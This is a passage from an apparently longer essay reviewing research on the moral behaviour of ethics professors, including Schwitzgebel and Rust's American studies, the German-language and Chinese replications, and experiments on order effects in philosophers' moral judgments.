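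But each of the four conditions had only about 35 people. Groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, a surprisingly large effect for reading one paragraph and thinking for two minutes. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two attempts to repeat the experiment with Czech students, one with 347 participants and one with 717. Neither found that time to think made the strong argument more persuasive relative to the weak one. In the larger study, the strong argument had slightly more effect than the weak one, with or without the delay. The researchers concluded that the original effect either does not exist or depends on the setting or the kind of people who take part.

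Paxton and his colleagues had also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after working through puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* records two attempts to repeat that finding, and both also failed. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports instead that people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules and no more attention to consequences.

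Two minutes is a very short time to give up a belief about incest. Even after weeks of work on his essay, Clarkson tried hard to disbelieve what he had written. The participants could also come to think that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong and live exactly as before, whereas someone who comes to think that eating meat is wrong has to decide whether to keep eating it.

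## American studies of ethicists' behaviour, 2006 to 2014

Many ethics professors have taught the arguments about eating meat for decades. They are also good at the kind of reasoning Kohlberg measured. James Rest reported in 1993 that even graduate students in moral philosophy reasoned in a very sophisticated way about similar dilemmas. If explicit reasoning improves anyone's conduct, it should have improved theirs. Eric Schwitzgebel began testing this in 2006 and did most of the later work with Joshua Rust, a philosopher at Stetson University.

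When Schwitzgebel asks ethicists whether their work should affect how they live, some ask in return whether he expects doctors to smoke less. In *The Moral Lives of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel (2015) answers that doctors apparently do smoke less than other people of similar socioeconomic background. The comparison is a little unfair to ethicists, because a doctor who quits smoking benefits herself, while an ethicist who gives away a tenth of her salary mostly benefits other people.

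Schwitzgebel and Rust's assumption that ethicists reflect more than their colleagues seems plausible. They suggest that someone who has just lectured on Kant's view of lying is more likely to stop and think when tempted to lie that afternoon. Many ethicists work on abstract questions, such as whether there are moral truths at all, which might prompt less of this kind of reflection. But in their 2009 survey, ethicists who worked on the most abstract questions scored 4.6 out of 8 on a combined measure of good conduct, close to the 4.7 scored by those who worked on applied questions.

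Their other assumption, that ethicists did not start out worse than other people, is harder to check, because Schwitzgebel and Rust had no records of ethicists from before those people took up ethics. Research on economists shows why the assumption matters. Economists had seemed more selfish than other people in several studies, and one explanation was that their theories had taught them to be. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2005) found that economics students at the University of Zurich did give less to charity than other students, but that they already gave less when they arrived.

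Most of the studies compare ethicists with other philosophers, who have similar training and work in the same departments. Some also include professors from other fields. Other philosophers also hear a lot of moral argument, so comparing ethicists with them probably understates any effect moral argument has.

### Missing library books

For *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), Schwitzgebel took titles that *Philosophical Review* had reviewed between 1990 and 2001 and asked an ethics professor to sort them into ethics and other philosophy. To focus on books that only specialists would borrow, he dropped any that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cited five or more times. This left 126 ethics titles and 149 others. In autumn 2006, he and an assistant looked up every copy in the online catalogues of 32 American and British academic library systems.

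They counted a book as missing if the catalogue listed it as missing or if it was more than a year overdue. They left out books that the borrower had lost and paid for. Of the 778 ethics books that were off the shelf, 66 were missing, compared with 52 of the 910 other philosophy books. The relative risk is the first proportion divided by the second:

66 / 778 ≈ 0.08483

52 / 910 ≈ 0.05714

0.08483 / 0.05714 ≈ 1.48

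An ethics book that had left the shelf was therefore about 48 per cent more likely to be missing than one of the others. (Schwitzgebel calls 1.48 an odds ratio, but it is the relative risk. The odds ratio, which compares missing books with those not missing, is 1.53.) The 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 1.05 to 2.11, so the true difference could be anything from tiny to a doubling. If ethics books had disappeared at the same rate as the others, about 44 would have been missing, so the result depends on about 22 additional missing books.

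The main weakness of *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* is that nobody knows who checked the books out, as the first commenter objected when Schwitzgebel (2006) raised the question on his blog. Choosing obscure titles makes it likely that the borrowers were philosophers, but they could easily have been graduate students, and not everyone who reads ethics is an ethicist. Several philosophers suggested that law students were to blame, but in the four law libraries in the sample, 7.0 per cent of the ethics books that were off the shelf were missing, compared with 8.5 per cent overall.

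Some missing books may have been put back on the wrong shelf, or packed by accident when someone moved to another university, rather than stolen. If ethicists were more forgetful, more of their books should also have been slightly overdue, but ethics books were no more likely than others to be less than a year late. Schwitzgebel could not rule out that readers love ethics books more or take them to the beach more often.

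He then looked at classics written before 1900 and found a larger gap. Among books that were off the shelf, 16.7 per cent of the ethics books were missing, compared with 8.4 per cent of the others. Nearly a third of the off-shelf copies of Mill's *Utilitarianism* were missing. Undergraduates borrow many of these books, so this result is weaker evidence about professors than the first. Both results count against the idea that studying ethics makes people noticeably more careful with other people's property, though neither proves that it makes them steal.

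### What colleagues think

Colleagues have a general impression of a person's character, whereas library records cover only one small kind of conduct. In 2007 Schwitzgebel and Rust set up a table at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional society for philosophers in the United States. According to *The Moral Behaviour of Ethicists* (2009), 277 passers-by filled in a questionnaire in return for chocolate, without knowing its topic in advance.

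One version asked whether ethicists behave better than other philosophers. Of 136 people, 35 per cent thought ethicists behaved better, 46 per cent about the same, and 19 per cent worse. The other version asked people to rate the ethicist in their own department whose name came next after theirs in the alphabet, and a specialist in metaphysics or epistemology chosen the same way. This prevented them from picking colleagues who behaved unusually well or badly. Of 125 people, 44 per cent rated the ethicist higher and 30 per cent lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

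Loyalty could also explain the favourable ratings of ethicists. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, report that those who favoured ethicists were mainly ethicists themselves. Other philosophers split about evenly between rating ethicists better, the same and worse.

### Votes, slammed doors and emails from nobody

Rust and Schwitzgebel also compared professors' voting records in five American states by matching names with voter lists. Ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields all voted about 1.1 times a year. Political scientists voted about 10 to 15 per cent more often, so the records could reveal a difference of that size between groups. Political scientists may vote more because people interested in elections choose the field. But if studying politics does make people vote more, studying the duty to vote does not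 seem to have the same effect.

At American Philosophical Association meetings, observers recorded how audiences behaved in ethics sessions and in other sessions. People talked audibly during a talk 15 times in 1,476 audience-hours of ethics and 12 times in 1,324 audience-hours of other philosophy. In ethics sessions, 18 per cent of those who came or went during a talk let the door slam, compared with 24 per cent in other sessions. This difference may not reflect better behaviour, because the slams were not independent events and one noisy door can account for many of them. In typical sessions, the rate was slightly higher for ethics (18 per cent against 15).

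About one person in six left a cup behind in both kinds of session, and about one in eight left other litter. At sessions on environmental ethics, only 2 of 67 people left litter, compared with about 8 expected at the usual rate. This is weak evidence that people behave better on the exact subject they study, because it was one comparison among many, the number of people was small, and those who go to talks on the environment may always have been tidy.

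Philosophers on the programme were also supposed to pay a modest registration fee, which the APA collected on an honour system at the time. From 2006 to 2008, 74 per cent of participants in ethics sessions paid, compared with 76 per cent in other sessions.

The email study was the largest. Over almost a year, Rust and Schwitzgebel sent professors up to three short messages that seemed to come from undergraduates, asking, for example, about office hours or a course the professor was going to teach. Ethicists answered 62 per cent of them, other philosophers 59 per cent and professors in other fields 58 per cent. With 3,109 messages, the confidence interval for the difference between ethicists and other philosophers runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better for ethicists. These results are consistent with studying ethics having a modest benefit or none.

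The study tested how decently professors behaved by deceiving them, and they wrote 1,851 replies to fictitious students. Rust and Schwitzgebel have discussed whether the deception was justified, and admit to being "somewhat embarrassed" by the number of messages.

A post on the Blog of the APA, *Why Aren't Ethicists More Ethical?* (2019), notes that Schwitzgebel uses indicators that are common and easy to quantify. This limits the evidence, because nobody counted how often ethicists comfort a grieving student or speak up for a colleague mistreated by the department. Small courtesies are still a useful test because they require almost no sacrifice. If a lifetime of moral philosophy does not lead someone to carry a paper cup to the bin, the sacrifice involved can't be the reason. But ethicists may never think about paper cups, in which case the measure is weak evidence of what happens when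 they do reflect.

### The survey of 2009

Schwitzgebel and Rust wanted to study issues that ethicists do think about, and diet and charity were the obvious ones. Early in 2009 they sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in the five states for which they had voting records, and 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields answered. The professors rated nine acts on a scale from 1 (very morally bad) to 9 (very morally good). The first was stealing $1,000 from a house where one is a guest. Everyone rated it 3 or below except one ethicist, who rated it morally neutral.

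The researchers already had records for many of the people who did not reply to the survey, so they could compare them with those who did. Those who replied were a little more dutiful. They voted 1.17 times a year, against 1.03 for those who did not reply, and 68 per cent of the philosophers who replied belonged to the APA, against 52 per cent of those who did not. The gap in voting was largest among professors outside philosophy, who also had the lowest response rate. This may have made ethicists look slightly worse by comparison.

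#### Meat

The groups disagreed most about meat. Sixty per cent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, as did 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of other professors. But later in the survey, 37 per cent of ethicists said they had eaten the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of other philosophers and 45 per cent of other professors.

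Ethicists compare better with other professors when the question is vaguer. Asked how many times a week they ate meat, 27 per cent of ethicists said never, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers and about 13 per cent of other professors. Some respondents apparently understated how much meat they ate. Of those who claimed to eat it once a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the evening before, but at most one in seven would have if their answers were accurate. Understating was about equally common in all three groups, so it can't explain why more ethicists said they never ate meat.

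Schwitzgebel and Rust also split each group by its views on eating meat. Among ethicists who thought it was bad, 27 per cent had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52 per cent of ethicists who did not think so. The figures for professors outside philosophy were similar, at 23 and 51 per cent.

These figures make the null result less surprising. Suppose that professors outside philosophy kept eating as they do, given their opinions, but that 60 per cent of them came to condemn meat instead of 19 per cent. The share who had eaten it the night before would be

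0.60 × 23 + 0.40 × 51 ≈ 34 per cent,

instead of 45 per cent. Ethicists were at 37 per cent, about 8 points below the other professors, and the confidence interval for that gap runs from 18.5 points below to 2.2 points above. Even if a new opinion changed people's diets as much as the split suggests, a survey of this size would often fail to confirm it. The comparison with other philosophers is less encouraging, since they condemned meat less often than ethicists and ate slightly less of it, but the margin of error there is also about ten points.

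Opinion and diet differed most strikingly among women in philosophy. Of the 27 women philosophers born in 1960 or later, 22 thought eating meat was bad, compared with 3 of 41 older men in other fields. Yet 38 per cent of these women had eaten meat the evening before, almost the same share as among the other respondents. Because the group was so small, the true figure could easily be 20 percentage points lower.

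#### Charity

Ethicists also set higher standards for giving. Only 9 per cent of them denied that a typical professor should give to charity, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Among those who named a percentage above zero, ethicists suggested giving 5.9 per cent of income on average, and the others 4.8 per cent.

Ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did, but about as much as professors outside philosophy. Sixty-six per cent of ethicists said they gave at least 3 per cent of their income in 2008, compared with 63 per cent of professors outside philosophy and 42 per cent of other philosophers.

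The researchers also used the survey to measure charitable behaviour directly, by promising half the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they replied. Ethicists replied at the same rate, 59 per cent, with or without the promise. The promise raised the reply rate only from 52 to 55 per cent among professors outside philosophy, but from 59 to 67 per cent among other philosophers, who had reported giving the least.

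The two measures of charity conflict, and neither is very good. People may exaggerate what they give, and $10 is a small sum to a professor. Rust and Schwitzgebel doubt that responding to the promise of $10 reliably indicates generosity. The promise had about 9 points more effect on other philosophers than on ethicists, but the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so the evidence that the two groups differ is weak.

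#### Honesty

The groups behaved similarly on the remaining issues. About two-thirds of each were registered organ donors, and between 10 and 14 per cent of those eligible had given blood since the start of 2008. Around one in ten had not spoken to their mothers for more than a month, although professors outside philosophy were the most likely to report talking to theirs at least twice a month.

Checks against records showed that self-reports were much more accurate about voting than about answering student emails. Nearly everyone who claimed to have voted in the 2008 presidential election had done so. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three fake ones, only 31 per cent had answered all three. Some said later that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognized. Ethicists were no more truthful than other philosophers, since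 56 per cent of each group gave at least one answer that looked suspicious. Philosophers with two or more such answers condemned dishonesty in surveys more strongly than the rest did.

### Do ethicists live by their own standards?

A professor who sees nothing wrong with eating meat does not violate her own standards by ordering a steak. Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore also correlated people's views with their conduct within each group. A correlation of 0 would mean that people's views do not predict their conduct at all, and a correlation of 1 would mean that the two match perfectly.

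| Issue | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting (state records) | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Charity (self-report) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| All issues pooled | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Ethicists' behaviour matched their views most closely on voting and least closely on charity. On both issues they differed significantly from professors outside philosophy, but their differences from other philosophers could be due to chance. When the researchers pooled all the issues, the three groups did not differ detectably.

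Schwitzgebel and Rust think the voting result fits inert rationalization very well. Ethicists voted as often as everyone else, and their voting rates varied no more. If reasoning had led some to vote more and others less, their rates should have varied more. The simpler explanation seems to be that they voted as they would have anyway and adjusted their opinions to match.

But the spread would have grown very little. A correlation of 0.36 means that ethicists' views account for about 13 per cent of the variation in their voting, compared with 2 per cent for other philosophers. If the other causes of voting stayed the same, this difference would increase the standard deviation by only about 6 per cent, from 0.22 to 0.23, which a study of a few hundred people could easily miss. The figures are compatible with rationalization, but also with some ethicists acting on their conclusions.

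### Adding up seventeen measures

Most of these studies could detect only moderate or large differences. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, therefore combined them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of several studies. Apart from the poll about ethicists in general, they included every comparison they knew of, which makes it less likely that they missed unremarkable results. For each measure, they calculated how often ethicists and other philosophers engaged in counternormative behaviour, their term for doing what a common norm forbids.

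| Counternormative behaviour | Ethicists (%) | Other philosophers (%) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library book missing | 8.4 | 5.7 | 1.48 |
| Low rating from a colleague | 19.7 | 20.9 | 0.94 |
| Less than one vote a year | 37.6 | 31.8 | 1.18 |
| Talking during a presentation | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.12 |
| Letting a door slam | 18.2 | 24.4 | 0.74 |
| Leaving a cup behind | 16.8 | 17.8 | 0.94 |
| Leaving litter behind | 11.6 | 11.8 | 0.98 |
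| Not paying the conference fee | 25.8 | 24.4 | 1.06 |
| Not answering a student email | 38.3 | 40.8 | 0.94 |
| Not belonging to the APA | 38.4 | 38.1 | 1.01 |
| Not recently calling one's mother | 9.6 | 10.6 | 0.91 |
| Meat at the last evening meal | 37.3 | 33.3 | 1.12 |
| Not being an organ donor | 32.1 | 34.7 | 0.92 |
| Not recently giving blood | 87.0 | 86.2 | 1.01 |
| Reporting gifts under 3% of income | 33.7 | 57.9 | 0.58 |
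| No reply despite the $10 for charity | 41.2 | 32.6 | 1.27 |
| At least one suspicious answer | 55.6 | 56.3 | 0.99 |

(The chapter's own table has 31.7 per cent for other philosophers who were not organ donors, but its counts, 67 of 193, give 34.7.)

Many thoughtful people dispute some of these norms and see nothing wrong with skipping an election or letting their APA membership lapse. Schwitzgebel and Rust answer that most ethicists accept even the more doubtful norms. In the survey, 90 per cent of ethicists called regular voting good, and 66 per cent said the same about paying dues to one's academic society. The list is therefore a fair test of whether ethicists live up to what most of them believe, even if some of those beliefs are mistaken.

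The simplest way to combine the studies is to pool all their observations. Ethicists behaved counternormatively in 1,763 of 8,477 cases (20.8 per cent) and other philosophers in 2,022 of 9,568 (21.1 per cent). The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 against them, which seems to rule out all but a very small effect.

However, studies with more observations count for more in this total. Conference manners make up nearly half of the ethicists' cases, and what they ate for dinner about 2 per cent. The interval is also too narrow because it treats every case as independent, although the same professor may appear in several rows and the same person may have left both a cup and litter.

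Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore repeated the analysis, giving each measure equal weight. The rates rose to 30.1 per cent for ethicists and 31.0 per cent for other philosophers, because rare offences like talking no longer dominated, but the gap could still easily be due to chance. Ethicists' small advantage also depends on one measure, self-reported charity, which the $10 test contradicts. Without that measure, the averages would be about 29.9 per cent for ethicists and 29.4 per cent for the others.

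An average can also hide real differences that cancel out, such as when ethicists are kinder to animals but worse with library books. Schwitzgebel admits in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Role of the Philosopher* (2013) that his own research group had done all of these studies. Sneddon (2020) adds that the professors were English-speaking and mostly in North America. Independent researchers needed to repeat the work elsewhere, and some later did.

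### Stricter views, similar conduct

Inert discovery fits the overall pattern best of the four models. Ethicists held stricter views than professors outside philosophy about meat, charity, and blood and organ donation, but they did not clearly behave better. Rationalization has trouble explaining the stricter views, because someone who adjusted her opinions to excuse eating meat would be unlikely to conclude that eating meat was wrong. The epiphenomenalist view predicts that the groups would hold the same opinions, but they did not.

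This explanation fits the findings only partly. Calling the stricter views a "discovery" assumes that they are true, which no survey can show. If ethicists had learned demanding truths and ignored them, their conduct should also match their views less closely than other people's does, but that happened only with charity. Schwitzgebel and Rust preferred a mixture of models and thought it was probably right to reject the claim that ethicists behave better on average, though the figures are still consistent with a small benefit in some areas of life.

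There was no sign of destabilization either. On a seven-point score that combined several kinds of conduct, the three groups had almost the same average and spread, so ethicists did not divide into people who behaved unusually well and people who behaved unusually badly. But a score based on votes, phone calls and blood donations would hardly detect the rare professor who gives away half her salary.

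It also remains unclear whether studying ethics made these professors stricter. Eating meat was condemned by 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy, 45 per cent of other philosophers and 60 per cent of ethicists. This pattern could arise because hearing more of the arguments changed more minds, or because people who already worried about animals were more likely to study philosophy and those who worried most went into ethics.

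## Replications in Europe and China, and why ethicists behave like others

Two teams have repeated Schwitzgebel and Rust's questionnaire outside America, one in the German-speaking countries and one in mainland China. These surveys can show whether ethicists with different food and customs hold the same opinions about meat, and whether they behave any better.

### German-speaking professors

In a paper also called *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) surveyed 417 ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting the data. Both were graduate students, according to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*, and neither belonged to the group that had done all the American studies.

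Their ethicists reported behaving no better than other professors on the vast majority of issues. Hou and colleagues, who later compared these results with their own from China, say the groups did not differ in organ donation or membership of academic societies. The ethicists' opinions fit the American pattern less well, because on some issues ethicists and other philosophers held more lenient views than professors outside philosophy. This weakens inert discovery as a general account of ethicists, since those with lenient views have not discovered a demanding standard that they then ignore.

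Meat was the clear exception. Ethicists condemned eating it more strongly than the other groups did and reported eating less of it. The groups even differed in what they said they had eaten at their last evening meal, a question American ethicists had answered much like everyone else.

Only 29.5 per cent of the professors replied, about half the American rate. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on a comparison between two of them would be around 12 percentage points. Schönegger and Wagner also had only self-reports of behaviour, which weakens some of their findings more than others. People with strict standards have more reason to exaggerate their good conduct, so ethicists should have been the most likely to do so. They still did not report better conduct on most issues, which makes that result more credible. The difference in diet is harder to trust, because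 ethicists who condemn meat may have been embarrassed to admit eating it.

### Why meat and not money?

Sneddon (2020), in *Why do ethicists eat their greens?*, accepted the German-language result and asked why reflection would change what ethicists eat but hardly anything else they do. Charity is the obvious contrast, since ethicists have written a great deal about both animals and famine relief. He considered eleven psychological hypotheses of his own and one from Schönegger and Wagner, and found three plausible at this early stage.

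One explanation is that emotions support the judgment about meat more than they support ethicists' other judgments. Another is that people see some kinds of good conduct as a sacrifice, and the feelings this produces make it harder for them to act. A professor would probably notice the loss of a tenth of her salary more than the loss of meat from a meal. The last is social categorization. Vegetarians are a familiar social group, so someone who stops eating meat can come to think of herself as one of them, and her friends will remember it when they invite her to dinner.

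The hypothesis about cost explains the results on charity well, but not those on answering student emails and calling one's mother, which take very little effort. Social categorization explains these better, because people who answer their emails have no label like "vegetarian". But all three hypotheses depend on reflection having changed the ethicists' diets, and vegetarians may instead be more likely to become ethicists.

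It is also unclear whether German-speaking and American ethicists really differ. American ethicists were about twice as likely as professors outside philosophy to say they never ate meat. With samples this small, the same true difference could easily produce a significant result in one survey and a doubtful one in the other.

### Professors in mainland China

Hou and colleagues wrote to 4,482 professors at 754 Chinese universities, and 368 of them (8.2 per cent) completed the survey. They had identified ethicists from university websites, but at the end of the survey they asked respondents to classify themselves. Of the 187 respondents recruited as ethicists, 37 said they were philosophers of another kind and 21 said they were not philosophers. Since the final ethicist group had 151 people, about 22 must have moved into it from the other two groups.

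Letting people classify themselves was sensible, because some of the 21 probably taught courses in political education rather than doing research in philosophy. But the differences in charitable giving and in attitudes to honest voting depended on which classification the researchers used.

The researchers also adapted the questions. In the new theft question, a Mr Chen steals 10,000 yuan while visiting his neighbour, and 93 per cent of respondents gave this the worst possible rating. To reflect Confucian virtues, the researchers added questions about breaking appointments (righteousness), breaching etiquette at the flag-raising ceremony (manners) and lying (trustworthiness). At least nine in ten people in every group condemned all three, and all 368 respondents gave the same answer about how often they broke appointments. With so little variation, these questions had almost no chance of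 revealing a difference between ethicists and anyone else.

The table shows what the three groups in the Chinese survey reported about their own conduct.

| Self-reported conduct | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays dues to main academic society (%) | 76.2 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Always pays conference fees when required (%) | 98.0 | 93.3 | 95.5 |
| Voted honestly in the latest vote (%) | 79.5 | 80.0 | 80.4 |
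| Meals with meat per week | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Share of income given to charity in 2019 (%) | 7.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Student emails answered (%) | 94.7 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| Days since last contact with mother | 7.4 | 9.8 | 15.1 |

Only the rows on dues, meat and charity contain statistically significant differences. Hou and colleagues write that ethicists had a stricter attitude to paying dues and paid more often, which they take to confirm the booster view. Their figures contradict the claim about attitudes. Ethicists rated paying dues at 6.70 on the nine-point scale, while professors outside philosophy gave it the highest rating, 7.28, but were much less likely to pay. Some Chinese academic societies do not require dues, so the difference in payment may reflect the societies' rules more than the professors' moral views.

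Ethicists were stricter about eating meat only in that they were more likely to call it morally neutral rather than good. About 85 per cent of ethicists called it neutral, compared with 62 per cent of professors outside philosophy, and most of the others called it good. Only five of the 368 respondents thought it was morally bad, and one of them was an ethicist. Yet ethicists reported eating meat at about one and a half fewer meals a week than professors outside philosophy. Rust and Schwitzgebel report a gap of 1.2 meals in the American survey, with averages of 4.1 for ethicists and 5.3 for professors outside philosophy.

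The gap was therefore about as large in China, where almost no ethicist condemned meat, as in America, where most did. This is some evidence against the view that moral arguments about animals explain the American gap, though the two gaps could have different causes, and the Chinese groups did not differ detectably in what they had eaten at their last dinner. A difference in diet between ethicists and their colleagues does not by itself show that an argument produced it.

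The Chinese opinions also suggest that studying ethics does not by itself make people condemn meat. Hou and colleagues attribute these opinions to a common view that people are part of an ecosystem and naturally eat other animals. Hou and colleagues cite Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and other Western books on the subject, and many Chinese ethicists presumably know their arguments too.

The low response rate is a serious problem for this survey, especially since ethicists were about three times as likely to reply as the others. Hou and colleagues suggest that the response rate partly reflects how professors treat their email. If so, ethicists did very well. But a historian who ignores a questionnaire about morality may still answer her students. Respondents also claimed to answer about 95 per cent of student emails. When researchers checked similar claims in America, they found them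 badly inflated, and there was no way to check the claims in either replication.

The researchers considered their sample more than large enough because they had based the required size on the effects in the American paper. But that paper reported only some of its effect sizes, and those that get reported tend to be larger. With groups of 151, 105 and 112, the study could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points in some good deed.

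FORRT's replication atlas lists only the German-language study as a replication of the work on ethicists. It omits the Chinese one, so it may omit others too.

### The same dilemmas in a different order

Haidt thought philosophers might be unusually able to follow an argument to a conclusion that their intuitions reject. If so, superficial features of a case should influence them less than they influence other people. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with familiar puzzles about a runaway boxcar about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man into its path. Many people accept flipping the switch, but most reject pushing the man.

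People who read Switch first usually approve of it and then condemn Push, but people who read Push first condemn it and then often judge Switch to be just as bad. In the original experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012) found that the order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other academics and people outside universities.

They then asked the philosophers, who by then had all read the same cases and differed only in the order, about the Doctrine of the Double Effect. This is the principle that using someone's death as a means to save others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of saving them, and it is the usual justification for treating Switch and Push differently. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of those who read Switch before Push endorsed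 the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push before Switch. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among people with doctorates who specialized in ethics or claimed competence in it, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

Jeremy Pierce, a philosopher who commented on the post, objected that fitting one's principles to one's judgments about cases is the proper way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that if philosophers' principles shift in response to something they would not accept as a reason, the principles are probably not guiding their judgments. This seems right, but it applies only if the shift is real and extends beyond questionnaires. Another commenter, Mike Otsuka, had suggested in print that philosophers might accept one well-known variant of the trolley problem because of the other cases they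 encountered with it. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialized in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Instead of Push, some respondents read Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops someone into the boxcar's path. Everyone rated the cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

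Switch's average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. The order mattered less for Drop (0.31) and Push (0.18). *Order effects in moral judgment*, a 2012 paper, had predicted something similar, arguing that order affects how people judge an act only if they normally accept it and an unacceptable act comes immediately before it. The share of people who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24 per cent when Switch came first to 45 per cent when it came second. Philosophers again showed about the same effect as everyone else.

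Half of the respondents were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, and fewer of them rated the two cases the same (39 per cent, compared with 54 per cent). But the order in which they read the cases affected their answers as much as it affected the others'.

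Of the philosophers, 77 per cent said they already knew these problems, 40 per cent said they had a stable opinion and 20 per cent said they were experts, but none of these groups was detectably steadier than other philosophers. Among ethics specialists, 26 per cent rated the cases the same in one order and 56 per cent in the other, compared with 42 and 52 per cent among the remaining philosophers. With only 99 specialists in the comparison, the difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that specializing in ethics makes people steadier.

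The wording of a choice also affected philosophers. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act, and they can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the problem described the options in terms of deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when it described them in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other respondents were 83 and 43 per cent.

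The psychologist David Mandel defends people who choose this way, arguing that they may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the safe option look better than the researchers intended. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts should have known the numbers were exact. They also point out that people's choices moved closer to an even split in the second problem, although the wording had not changed its meaning.

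However, the earlier result about principles did not replicate. In the new study, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading Switch first and 62 per cent after reading it second. The confidence interval excludes a shift as large as the 16 points in the earlier study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had changed several things, including some of the cases and the instructions to reflect. Only 66 philosophers took part under nearly the original conditions without knowing about the earlier research.

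They did find that 32 per cent of philosophers who had read Drop said that harming someone face to face is better than harming them less personally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. So there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts, and mixed evidence that it affects their principles. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later studies confirmed the finding about verdicts.

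These findings concern judgments about hypothetical cases, not conduct. A philosopher who changes her mind about a boxcar case may still have a steady view of her duty to her students. But if even specialists' considered judgments depend partly on which case they read first, it is less surprising that their reasoning has so little visible effect on how they live.

### Five explanations

Rust and Schwitzgebel offered five explanations of why ethicists behave like other people, but thought the evidence was too weak to choose between them. They wrote before either replication, and the newer results make some of the explanations seem more plausible than others.

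If reasoning mostly follows intuition, as Haidt believes, then years of practice at reasoning should not change anyone's behaviour much. Haidt cites the studies of ethicists as support, and the order effects also fit his view. The main evidence against his view, and against rationalization generally, is that so many American ethicists say eating meat is wrong but eat it themselves. Haidt could reply that these ethicists had an intuitive sympathy for animals before they read any philosophy. But he also allows that reasoning sometimes overrules intuition, and a theory that allows this is compatible with almost any result. Rust and Schwitzgebel think reasoning clearly does overrule intuition at times, and the question is how often.

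They also suggest that reflection may work only on narrow topics. An ethicist can think seriously about only a few practical questions, and working on euthanasia will not make her more likely to answer her emails. If so, ethicists should behave better on the subjects they study, and their opinions should change more than their conduct, because changing conduct takes additional effort. The German-language result on meat and the small amount of litter at sessions on environmental ethics both fit this explanation.

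The idea fits less well with the findings on charity, which ethicists have discussed at least as much as meat, and on the Chinese ethicists, who ate less meat without objecting to it. Rust and Schwitzgebel add that an ethicist who improves in one area might backslide in others, because a good deed can make people feel entitled to a bad one. The German-language survey shows little sign of this, since ethicists ate less meat and otherwise behaved about the same. A better test would compare specialists with other ethicists, for example by checking whether those who write about sexism treat their female students more fairly.

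Another possibility is that moral reasoning helps people see what is permissible rather than what is best. Rust and Schwitzgebel give the example of someone who sits on the couch while his spouse washes the dishes. He knows it would be better to help, so he wonders only whether he can get away with not helping. He may conclude that he has had the harder day and stay put, or realize that he hasn't and get up. If the two conclusions are about equally common, people who reflect a lot will do fewer things that are really wrong without doing more good on average.

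A cheeseburger ethicist may think that eating meat is bad but allowed. This fits the survey on meat well, because the questionnaire asked how good or bad an act was, not whether it was permissible. Hou and colleagues mention a related idea of Schwitzgebel's, that most people aim to be about as good as their peers. If so, an ethicist who learns that eating meat is worse than she thought, but sees her colleagues still doing it, would have little reason to stop.

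This explanation has difficulty with acts that are harder to excuse. Philosophers on a conference programme could seldom have had a good reason not to pay a modest fee, yet ethicists skipped it as often as others did. Rust and Schwitzgebel admit that it would be convenient for their explanation if taking library books were permissible more often than people think. If their model is right, fewer ethicists should also behave very badly or very well, but in the American survey behaviour varied about as much in every group.

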